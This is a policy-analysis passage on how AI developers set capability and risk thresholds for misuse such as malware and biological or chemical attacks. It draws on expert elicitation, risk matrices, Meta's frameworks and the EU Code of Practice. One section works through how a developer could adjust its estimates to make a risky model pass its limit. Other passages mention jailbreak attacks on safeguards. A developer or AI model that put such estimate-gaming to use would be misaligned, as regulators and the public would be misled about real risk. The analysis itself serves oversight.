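Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to measure a link of this kind for cybercrime. They considered a gang that has already tricked its way into a large American company's systems and wants to develop and install malware on them. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the gang would have a 25% chance of success at this step. The researchers chose five Cybench problems, which had taken the fastest human team between seven minutes and five and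 a half hours. For each problem, they asked experts to estimate the gang's chance of success if that problem were the hardest of the five its AI model could solve.

The researchers invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity, and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. For each problem, the experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the final answers of the five experts with published estimates for every problem, three in Group A and two in Group B.

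| Fastest human team's time on the hardest problem the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups disagreed about how much contest problems resemble real crime. Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than a contest, with many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a model well for it.

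Suppose a developer allowed the chance of success at this step to rise by ten percentage points, to 35%. If we draw straight lines between each group's average answers, Group A's threshold is a problem that takes the fastest team about 25 minutes, and Group B's is one that takes about 280 minutes. According to Murray and colleagues, leading models of late 2024 could reliably solve most problems that took up to 32 minutes, which puts them past Group A's threshold but far below Group B's.

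The experts may also have influenced one another. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard a problem was and more on how closely it resembled a real network. The researchers had divided the experts by employer, not by opinion, so an expert might have given different answers in the other group. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimates with each problem, because the problems came in order of difficulty. With five experts and 15 minutes per problem, the averages are worth little. The disagreement is more informative, because another hacking contest would not resolve it. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as trials of how much a model helps people.

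In a later, more thorough study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one attack scenario, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Both patterns make thresholds harder to set, because a developer most needs to know about models that can do the hardest tasks, and in the running example the two quantities, attempts and deaths, affect the limit as much as the chance of success does.

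A single risk model can contain dozens of estimates, each for about five levels of capability, and can take a panel of experts up to a month of part-time work. The researchers therefore used AI models to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human ones, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks. The simulated experts were also more certain of their answers. A developer that replaced its human panel with a simulated one would probably get a looser threshold and be more confident in it. The researchers do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions.

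For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study provides one point on such a curve. The median forecast for a model that matches top virologists on a troubleshooting test implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year than the baseline, or 24 times the tolerance in the running example. The developer should therefore set its threshold below this score, but would need estimates for weaker models to decide how far below.

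A developer could measure practical skill directly instead of relying on test scores, but detecting a small enough change could require a very large trial. In the scenario in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, AI gives another 10% of science graduates the skill to make influenza, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. If deaths rise in proportion to the share of graduates with the skill, a tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year allows an increase of only 0.04 percentage points. The paper assumes that about 1% of these graduates already have the skill, so a trial would have to detect a rise from 1% to 1.04%. Doing that reliably would take nearly a million people in each group. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would allow a rise of about 0.4 points, but the trial would still need more than 10,000 people in each group, compared with 153 in total in the laboratory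 trial described earlier.

Under a tolerance this strict, no feasible trial could show that a model was below the limit, so the developer would have to add safeguards as soon as it had any good reason to think the model helped.

### When estimates vary by orders of magnitude

A derived threshold can look much more precise than the estimates behind it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities* estimates the total toll in the scenario above at 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000, a roughly 250-fold difference. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their typical range was proportionally even wider, from 550 to 250,000.

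If the running example were that uncertain, its limit of 1 percentage point could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 16 points. On the invented biology test, a limit of 0.06 points would correspond to a score below 20%, and a limit of 16 points might correspond to a capability too high for the test to measure.

As with the epidemic forecasts, the median estimate is the wrong one to use, because a few very high possibilities pull the average above it. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution with a 250-fold range, the average is about four times the median. A developer that used the median should therefore cut its limit from 1 point to about 0.25, and its test threshold from 50% to just under 30%.

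The method can also miss some risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its experts describe their uncertainty about average damage but not how much worse than average an attack could be. If a few attacks cause most of the harm, the method probably underestimates the total, so the paper recommends that developers model extreme events separately. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although more people might try if success became more likely. In the running example, if a model that raised the chance of success by 1 percentage point also doubled the number of attempts to ten, it would cause at least 100 expected deaths a year instead of 50.

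New evidence can bring the estimates closer together. Parry and colleagues found that the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial and saw one another's answers. Conformity could explain some of that narrowing, and forecasters who agree can still be wrong.

Because of this uncertainty, the developer cannot use the calculation to tell whether the right limit is 0.5 or 2 points. But the developer can still use it to update the limit consistently as reports of attempts come in, and to check an existing threshold. For example, a threshold that allows a rise of 20 points is outside even the very wide range above.

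Some of the choices depend on values rather than evidence. Koessler and colleagues regard the treatment of uncertainty as a value judgement, because a stricter limit prevents more harm but also holds back more useful models.

### Adjusting estimates to get the desired threshold

Wide uncertainty also makes it easy to cheat. Suppose the developer wants to release a model that adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success. With its original estimates and safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, it should expect 150 deaths a year, three times its tolerance. It now lowers its estimate of attempts from five to three and of deaths per success from 10,000 to 7,000, and decides that its safeguards stop 92.5% of attempts:

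> 3 × 0.03 × 0.075 × 7,000 ≈ 47 expected deaths

The model is now within the limit. Each change is small compared with the disagreements among experts, so nobody could prove that any one change was wrong.

A developer that states its risk tolerance in advance can no longer decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable. But it also has a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate, a danger that Koessler and colleagues recognise.

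One proposed remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step, because someone who sees only one step cannot easily aim for a particular total. For a biological attack, one person would assess how much the model helps an attacker come up with the idea, and others would assess how much it helps with acquiring the organism, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but the assessors would still know that the developer prefers low numbers. If each of the five lowered their estimate by 20%, the combined chance of success would fall by about two-thirds, cutting expected deaths from 150 to 49. The developer could also influence the result by choosing the assessors or defining the steps. None of the five would estimate the number of attempts or the deaths per success.

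Using separate assessors for each step might also make honest estimates less accurate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends keeping the same experts for a whole risk model, because estimating one step helps them estimate the others. It also warns that experts who judge narrow steps separately may each imagine a different attack, so the combined figure describes no attack that could really happen. A developer could reduce this problem by giving every assessor the same detailed scenario, as long as someone independent wrote it.

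Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own. This would take regulators a lot of time and expertise, but they have some information developers lack, including intelligence about how many people might attempt an attack. If a government supplied the figures for attempts and deaths, the developer would no longer control the two quantities that are easiest to adjust. The developer would still estimate how much its model helps and how well its safeguards work, which outsiders can test if they have access.

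For that part, Campos and colleagues want independent organisations to vet the tests and run their own. Within the company, they want the people who advise on risk to be separate from those who make the decisions. These measures would make it harder to misreport a score or the strength of a safeguard, but a developer could still choose the more optimistic of two expert panels to interpret the score. In the malware study, that choice alone moved the threshold from a 25-minute problem to a 280-minute one.

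Campos and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance and both kinds of indicator before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. If the developer published them then, everyone could see any later change. But Campos and colleagues also expect the developer to forecast the model's capabilities from earlier, smaller models so that it can prepare safeguards. The developer could use the same forecast to set a threshold slightly above the score it expected.

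Limited evidence suggests that expert reviewers notice bad estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed 12 probabilities without knowing that three of them, and the reasons given for them, had been falsified. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data, and he might not have noticed estimates that were only 20% too low.

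The best protection against understated risk is a prediction that someone can check. One of the same team's risk models predicts a substantial increase in the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can reliably do all the tasks in BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. Security companies should be able to see whether that happens, although they might struggle to prove that a particular AI model was responsible. Their data could show within a year or two that a developer had understated cyber risk. In the biological example, a developer at its limit would expect one additional successful attack every 200 years, which is too rare to provide a similar check.

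## How do designs that combine severity, likelihood and capability work?

A developer that does not trust a full risk calculation can still build some of its judgements about likelihood and harm into its thresholds. It can sort threats into broad bands, start from a disaster it wants to prevent, or attach risk estimates to levels of capability. These designs can lead to different decisions about the same model.

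Take an imaginary model, M, that helps people with science degrees make a chemical weapon. Its developer makes the following estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% |
| Chance of success with M's full help | 1.5% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 400 |
| Share of attackers that extra safeguards would stop | 90% |

Without the extra safeguards, M adds 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 successful attacks a year, which means roughly a 5% chance of an additional attack and 20 expected deaths. With the safeguards, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected deaths to two. Suppose also that a rival company already sells a model that helps attackers just as much.

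### Severity-likelihood tiers

The simplest design is a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, which analysts call a risk matrix. The cell that a threat falls into determines the safeguards. An invented example might look like this:

| Chance of an attack in a year | 10–100 deaths | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | Enhanced | Strict | Do not release |
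| 1–10% | Basic | Enhanced | Strict |
| 0.1–1% | Basic | Basic | Enhanced |

M starts in the middle cell, so it needs enhanced safeguards. Once they are in place, the chance of an attack drops to 0.5% and M moves down to a "basic" cell. The developer should still keep the safeguards, so the table has to specify whether its likelihoods apply before or after mitigation. It also has to specify a baseline, because M adds no risk compared with the rival's model and, by that measure, does not belong in the table.

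AI developers have adopted parts of this design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high, and that NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability. Neither company appears to connect its ratings to detailed scenarios. Raman and colleagues recommend severity bands that each widen roughly tenfold, such as 0–10 deaths and then 11–100, because possible harms range from a few deaths to millions.

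Wide bands can put very different risks in the same cell. The middle cell covers likelihoods of 1–10% and tolls of 100–1,000 deaths, so its expected harm ranges from 0.01 × 100 = 1 death a year to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. A developer that tolerates ten expected deaths a year would require the same safeguards for a threat at a tenth of its limit as for one at ten times its limit.

A matrix can also put threats in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Here are three threats that fall close to the boundaries in the invented table:

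| Threat | Chance in a year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11% | 1,100 | 1.2 | Enhanced |
| B | 0.9% | 900 | 8.1 | Basic |
| C | 1.1% | 110 | 1.2 | Enhanced |

B gets the weakest safeguards, although its expected harm is almost seven times that of A or C. A is slightly over the severity line and C is slightly over the likelihood line, while B is just under both. Cox found that when more severe harms are less likely, as they are here, a matrix can rank risks less accurately than random guessing. This is a serious problem for AI developers because they generally expect the worst disasters to be the rarest.

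A developer can also change the result by dividing up a threat. If M's developer listed ten chemical agents separately, each with a 0.5% chance of use, all ten would fall into "basic" cells, though the total would still be 20 expected deaths a year. Narrower bands would not prevent this, though they would reduce the spread within each cell. But forecasters may not be able to choose between them. In the survey of 77 forecasters described earlier, the highest quarter of estimates were at least 200 times the lowest quarter.

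Defenders of matrices reply that even a coarse table makes a developer consider likelihood. This is an advantage over frameworks based only on whether a harm is possible. M's developer has to choose a row, and an outsider can dispute the choice. If a critic had evidence of 20 attempts a year instead of five, the estimated chance of an attack would rise to nearly 20% and M would need strict safeguards.

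The reply is weaker if the developer already has reasonable estimates, because the developer could multiply, say, a 5% chance by 400 deaths and compare the result with its tolerance. The matrix would then only discard information. A matrix is most useful to a developer that can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance but cannot be more precise than that.

The cells also show how the developer weighs frequent small attacks against rare large ones, which a single limit on expected deaths would not. All three "enhanced" cells cover expected harms from 1 to 100 deaths a year, so this developer treats the two as equally bad. If it were especially worried about large disasters, it could change the bottom-right cell to "strict", and everyone could see the change.

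### Outcome-first thresholds

Another design uses outcome-based thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as a possible "conceptual link between capability and risk thresholds". The developer first names an outcome it considers intolerable, then sets out how someone could bring it about and tests whether its model would make that possible.

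Meta (2025) built its *Frontier AI Framework* this way. One of its outcomes was the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. One threat scenario for this outcome was that small groups of such people would learn to carry out complex laboratory work. A model reached the Critical threshold if Meta could not mitigate the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta would then stop development. A model reached the High threshold if it provided "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario, and Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

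M would probably not have been Critical under these rules, because a few attackers succeed without it. Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with existing resources, including existing AI models, and the rival's model helps attackers just as much. So M could have counted as Moderate rather than as providing significant uplift, even though it triples attackers' chance of success. Meta could then have released it without the safeguards that cut expected deaths from 20 to two.

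The word "uniquely" is a problem whenever two models are equally capable. If two companies released models like M in the same week, each could argue that without its model, attackers would have used the other one. Neither model would uniquely enable the attacks, even if every attack required one of them.

Meta's framework accounted for likelihood mainly by considering barriers to harm. If a model seemed to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting materials. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and assess the model again, possibly moving it down to High. This is more realistic than assuming that every capability leads to harm. But the framework did not require Meta to assess how strong the obstacle was, and an obstacle that stops half of attackers leaves much more risk than one that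 stops nearly all of them.

Meta has since replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's entry in the earlier comparison of biological thresholds is therefore out of date. Under the new framework, a model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It is Critical if developing it further could do so, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

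The baseline changed too. In 2025, an outcome counted as "net new" if nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools and resources. The new version specifies existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". A rival's model therefore no longer gives Meta an obvious reason to ignore M, which would probably be rated High.

In other respects the new version is more permissive. The 2025 version headed its response to a Critical model "Stop development". The current version heads it "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". So more models could count as Critical, but the consequences are less drastic.

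Meta now also publishes some numerical cutoffs. For two of the three cyber outcomes, a model stays below High if it solves fewer than 75% of a set of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it High and gives it harder tests. One example of a High result is breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alarms.

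For biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable release is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the prompts in the BioTIER test, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. These figures work like the key risk and key control indicators of the previous section, but Meta does not derive them from a likelihood of harm. If M met a similar standard and 40% of real attackers got no help, it would still cause 12 expected deaths a year, though the Astra example showed that a refusal rate is not the same as the share of attackers stopped.

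Meta applied the framework to its model Muse Spark in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" for release in the Meta AI product. The framework defines an acceptable level as the risk posed by a model that could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. What counts as acceptable therefore depends on the meaning of "substantially", just as older capability thresholds depended on the meaning of "significantly".

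Naming outcomes makes a developer's concerns clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta's 2025 framework 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words, the highest score of the 12 companies. It gave xAI 50% for a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 400 people would exceed xAI's figure, but a reader of Meta's framework would have to decide whether the attack was "medium-impact". Neither company specifies how likely such an attack would have to be.

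### Capability tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) keeps capabilities at the centre and surrounds them with judgements about risk. For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer that signs the Code must:

1. **Estimate the risk.** The estimate must cover both the probability and the severity of harm. It can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", and a risk matrix is one permitted format.
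2. **Define tiers.** The developer must define them in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
3. **Justify its standard.** The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.
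4. **Leave a safety margin.** The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that attackers get around.
5. **Act on the result.** The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

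The chapter requires tiers for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a developer can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

M's developer might define its chemical tiers by how often science graduates complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest laboratory steps with the model's help. In tier 1, the model could give no measurable help. In tier 2, it could double their success rate, and in tier 3, they could succeed more than half the time. If M is in tier 2, tier 3 meets the requirement for a tier that M has not reached.

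The developer then has to decide whether M is acceptable with its safeguards. Suppose the developer's limit is five expected deaths a year. On the developer's best estimates, M causes two, so it passes. To add a safety margin, the developer assumes that M adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 1, and that safeguards stop 80% of attackers instead of 90%. Expected deaths rise to 5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 400 = 8, and M fails. The developer would have to strengthen the safeguards or restrict M's release.

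The Code does not set the limit of five deaths or the size of the margin. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, says developers must quantify the margin, but the chapter requires only an "appropriate" one. A developer could probably comply by rating the probability "unlikely" and the severity "high", then explaining in words why it accepts that combination.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. In its view, the main protection is that developers must set their criteria before they decide on a release. Developers could still nudge their risk estimates downwards, as in the previous section's example.

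Some of what developers must write down is easier to check. METR (2025) published a framework template, based mainly on the chapter, that includes a section on when the developer expects to reach higher tiers. If a developer predicted it would reach tier 3 in two years but got there in six months, a regulator would have good reason to distrust its other forecasts.

### Choosing between capability and risk terms

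A framework can also define thresholds by capability for some hazards and by risk for others. Raman and colleagues, who propose thresholds for eight kinds of "intolerable" risk, choose between the two mainly according to what people can measure. They suggest a strict capability threshold where tests or uplift trials closely track the danger, as they might for CBRN weapons. For harms that build up as people use a model, such as misinformation, they suggest considering risk estimates and the model's tendencies together.

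Their weapons threshold is therefore a model "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack. Their threshold for economic disruption is an outcome in which AI displaces so many workers, without remedies such as a basic income, that large groups have no means to live. For discrimination, they suggest treating the gap between two groups as small if one group's rate of good outcomes is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the other's. An auditor can calculate that ratio from ordinary decisions about loans or jobs, but there are very few chemical attacks to count.

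M would cross the weapons threshold because it triples attackers' chance of success. Its developer couldn't excuse this just by pointing to the rival's model, since Raman and colleagues warn against using other AI models as the only baseline, because each release would make the next one look safer. M's safeguards might not help, because Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should be applied without counting safeguards that attackers can easily bypass. M could then be intolerable at two expected deaths a year, although the Code would let its developer accept eight.

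These designs take likelihood into account. Giving novices knowledge of CBRN weapons, for example, might be tolerable if the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Without reliable estimates of that chance, the designs set a cautious capability threshold instead. Ideally, each threshold would also include a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood. The designs also recommend using a matrix of likelihood and impact to identify intolerable risks, but warn that relying on it alone could draw attention away from dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

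For now, a margin of safety largely takes the place of a probability estimate. For models whose weights anyone can download, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. But a model that scores halfway to expert level on a test does not necessarily pose half the risk of an expert-level model. The threshold is very cautious if attackers fail until they have nearly all of an expert's skill, but it may come too late if most of the danger comes from basic advice.

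They are clearer about uncertain test results: if the range of plausible uplift includes the threshold, they ask evaluators to run a larger study. Suppose "substantially" meant multiplying novices' success by 1.5. The best estimate from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would fall below that threshold, but the range of plausible values would include 1.5, so evaluators would need to run a larger trial.

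### Which judgements each design reveals

The table compares what a reader would learn from each design if a developer followed it but published nothing further.

| Judgement | Severity-likelihood tiers | Meta's current framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad the harm would be | Stated as a band | Described in words | Estimated, perhaps only in words |
| How likely it is | Stated as a band | Mostly hidden | Estimated, perhaps only in words |
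| How much the model helps | Hidden inside the likelihood | Partly stated, through scenarios and test scores | Stated in the tiers |
| How well safeguards work | Hidden, unless the table gives likelihoods before and after | Partly stated, through refusal rates | Assessed, with a safety margin |
| How much risk is acceptable | Shown by the cells that allow release | Hidden in "substantially" and "acceptable" | Chosen and justified by the developer |

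The EU column is the fullest, but it mostly benefits regulators. Developers give their frameworks and reports to the EU's AI Office, and only have to publish summaries when these are necessary for dealing with systemic risks. The public could learn more from a cruder matrix on a company's website.

None of the designs requires a developer to publish how many attempts it expects, even though that number links a capability to a likelihood. A developer could use it to derive capability tiers from the rows of a matrix. In the invented table, "enhanced" safeguards for an attack that kills 400 people begin at a 1% yearly chance. A model reaches 1% by adding 0.2 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success if there are five attempts a year, or 0.05 points if there are 20. A developer that published both the row and the capability tier would reveal roughly how many attempts it expected,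 and outsiders could compare that number with police and intelligence reports.

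## Is it reasonable to leave the risk judgement unstated?

A developer may keep its estimates of attempts and deaths private because it doubts they are worth much, or because it has something to hide. Forecasts of biological risk differ by factors of hundreds. Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the risk model or on the probabilities to put into it.

Because the risks are deeply uncertain, developers have a serious case for leaving the risk judgement unstated. A simple rule can work better than a poor estimate. People who disagree about probabilities can still agree on a trigger for action, and it is easier for outsiders to check whether a developer followed a trigger than whether its estimates were honest. All three arguments have support from other fields, but under conditions that AI thresholds only partly meet.

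### Simple rules and poor estimates

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out probabilities from the rules of a game or from past records, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that methods designed for risk often do badly under uncertainty. *Homo heuristicus in the financial world* (Neth, Meder and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, gives an example from investing. Harry Markowitz's prize-winning formula finds the most profitable mix of assets for a given level of risk. To use it on 100 assets, an investor has to estimate 5,150 quantities from past prices. The alternative, which Markowitz himself used, is to put the same amount of money into every asset, which requires no estimates. When the two methods were compared, the formula did no better than the equal split.

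The reason is statistical. Leaving aside noise in the measurements,

> prediction error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far off a method is on average. Variance is how much its answers change with the data it happens to get. A fixed rule has no variance because it ignores the data.

Suppose a developer is looking for the right capability threshold, and scores mistakes by measuring them in factors of ten and squaring the result. A fixed rule that is always off by a factor of about three misses by about 0.5, so its squared error is about 0.25. Expert panels might be right on average, but if a typical panel misses by a factor of ten in either direction, the squared error is 1, about four times as large. If better data reduced the typical miss to a factor of two, the squared error would fall to about 0.09, and the developer should trust the panel.

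According to Neth and colleagues, simple rules have the advantage when uncertainty is high, relevant data are scarce and there are many options to compare. The first two conditions clearly hold for AI risk, and a risk model with dozens of estimates has much the same problem as Markowitz's formula. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) found in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* that simple methods can beat complex ones for calculating how much capital banks need, especially if extreme losses are more common than standard models assume. Deaths from epidemics probably follow a similar pattern.

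But a simple rule also has to suit the environment where people use it, and in banking researchers can test whether it does. Neth and colleagues describe a short series of questions for spotting fragile banks. A bank is high-risk if its assets are more than 25 times its capital. Otherwise, it is low-risk if its loans are less than 1.5 times its retail deposits, and if they aren't, its rating depends on a third ratio. The cut-offs are illustrative, but in simulations such rules were about as accurate as much more complex statistical models. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators often predicted which banks would fail in the global financial crisis better than complex ones.

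These researchers had records of real bank failures, but there are no such records of AI-assisted epidemics, so nobody can tell whether a fixed capability threshold is off by a factor of three or a factor of 1,000. In the example above, the rule beat the panel only because the rule's bias was small. If the bias were a factor of 1,000, the rule's error would be nine times the panel's.

Anyone who uses a simple rule still has to judge harm. Wherever regulators put a cut-off, they will miss some fragile banks and flag some sound ones. Neth and colleagues point out that a regulator who wants to catch as many fragile banks as possible has to accept more false alarms. How many to accept depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and an AI developer has to make the same judgement.

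Neth and colleagues also don't want anyone to hide how a rule was made. They accept that a simple rule can rest on complicated calculations, and they count the transparency of its design among its advantages. Their argument therefore supports having simple thresholds but gives little reason to leave them unexplained.

### Testing a policy against several risk models

Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, has helped develop a method called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) writes that the aim is "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the best policy. With this method, they start with possible policies, test each against many plausible futures, and see where it fails. They look for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if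 it is not the best in any.

In an early application to climate policy, analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology in 1,611 simulated futures. All the futures matched the historical record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies proved robust. Policies of this kind often pair a signpost, which is a development to watch for, with an action to take if it appears, and a capability threshold has the same structure.

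A fixed trigger can be more robust than an estimate, as a hypothetical example shows. A new model raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Extra safeguards would stop 90% of attackers from benefiting, but they would block some medical research that would have saved 20 lives a year.

One developer uses a fixed trigger and adds the safeguards to any model that raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by at least 0.1 percentage points. Another relies on its single best estimate, which is that there will be one attempt a year and that each success would kill 5,000 people. On that estimate, the model causes ten deaths a year on average, and the second developer leaves the safeguards out because they would save nine lives but lose 20.

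The table gives the total expected deaths a year, including those from blocked research, if each of three risk models were true.

| Risk model | Attempts a year | Deaths per success | Total deaths with the fixed trigger | Total deaths with the single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5,000 | 21 | 10 |
| Middle | 5 | 10,000 | 30 | 100 |
| High | 10 | 500,000 | 1,020 | 10,000 |

If both developers tolerate 50 deaths in total, the trigger gives an acceptable result under the low and middle models, while the single estimate does so only under the low one. Compared with the single estimate, the trigger leads to 11 more deaths if the low model is true and 70 fewer if the middle one is.

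People don't need to agree on probabilities to see that the trigger is the better choice here. Someone deciding between the low and middle models would have to be more than 86% sure of the low one to prefer leaving the safeguards out. If they were deciding between the low and high models, a chance of about one in 800 that the high one was true would justify the safeguards.

The trigger does well partly because false alarms do little harm. If the safeguards caused 500 deaths a year instead of 20, the trigger would lead to 501 deaths under the low model, compared with ten without safeguards, and 510 under the middle one, compared with 100. The trigger also does well because the second developer's estimate was too low. With the middle estimate, that developer would have added the safeguards too. With the high estimate, it would have realised the safeguards were not enough and might have held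 the model back, which the developer with the trigger had no reason to consider.

The trigger can also be set at the wrong level. An AI model that raised the chance of success by 0.05 points would not reach the trigger, but under the high model it would cause 2,500 deaths a year.

Lempert's method is therefore demanding, because analysts have to write down the risk models, the possible policies and what counts as an acceptable result. Readers can tell that the 0.1-point trigger is fairly robust only because the table includes attempts, deaths and the cost of safeguards. If a developer published the trigger alone, readers couldn't tell whether the policy was robust or reckless. None of the frameworks described earlier includes a published test of this kind, so although they resemble robust policies, nobody can confirm from them that they are.

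### Agreement without shared reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Some supporters of a law protecting an endangered species value nature for its own sake, others want stable ecosystems, and others think the species might one day yield a medicine. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote its first guidelines in the 1980s, its members disagreed about whether the main purpose of punishment was to deter crime or to give offenders what they deserved, so they started from typical past sentences instead.

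A capability threshold can work in the same way. Suppose two executives agree that either the low risk model or the middle model in the table is true, but one gives the low risk model a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%. Both should support the trigger. If the company had to agree on a probability first, they might not have settled on one by the time the AI model was ready for release.

For this to work, people have to agree about the case in front of them. The Sentencing Commission could look up past sentences, but AI developers have to agree that a particular model has reached the threshold, and vague wording can hide disagreement. If a threshold refers to models that "significantly help" an attacker, one executive may have in mind a doubling of the chance of success and another a tenfold increase. They will discover the difference only when a model doubles the chance. Sunstein accepts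 that people who cannot agree on a particular case sometimes have to move to more general reasons. The executives would then need to have the discussion about risk that they had avoided by using the vague threshold.

They would also need it whenever the threshold had to change. If attacks became twice as common, an executive who had supported the threshold because she thought attacks were rare would want to lower it. A colleague who had supported it because he trusted the safeguards might see no reason to.

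People can agree on a decision for different reasons and still make those reasons public. Judges who agree on a verdict but not on the reasoning often publish separate opinions. Companies could similarly adopt a common threshold and each publish its own risk model. This would preserve the agreement and let outsiders know what each company had assumed.

### Can outsiders check a trigger?

An outsider needs evidence about terrorists to challenge an estimate of five attempts a year. It seems easier to challenge a developer's compliance with a trigger, because the model either has the required safeguards or does not.

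Neth and colleagues make a similar argument about banks. Complex regulations have many exceptions for a bank to exploit, so a simple, precise rule may be harder to get around and violations easier to detect and punish. They admit this is speculative because financial regulators had not tried simple rules. They also recognise that regulated companies may look for ways around any rule, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fall just below American export limits.

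Published thresholds at least give critics something to hold a company to. Around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, compared the company's conduct with its promises. That comparison would have been harder to make if Anthropic had said only that it would manage risks responsibly.

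But outsiders can check a trigger only if they can observe what sets it off. Foreign governments can estimate a missile's range by watching it fly, but they cannot watch a model "significantly help" a novice. The developer runs most of the relevant tests and chooses which results to publish. Even the safeguards are hard to see from outside. No outsider appears to have noticed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were missing from its contractors' platforms for almost a year.

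Compliance is also weak evidence that the threshold was in the right place. A developer could set its threshold ten times too high and still comply fully, and an auditor who knew only the threshold would have no grounds to object.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic has tested this defence in practice. Its policy used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was meant to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

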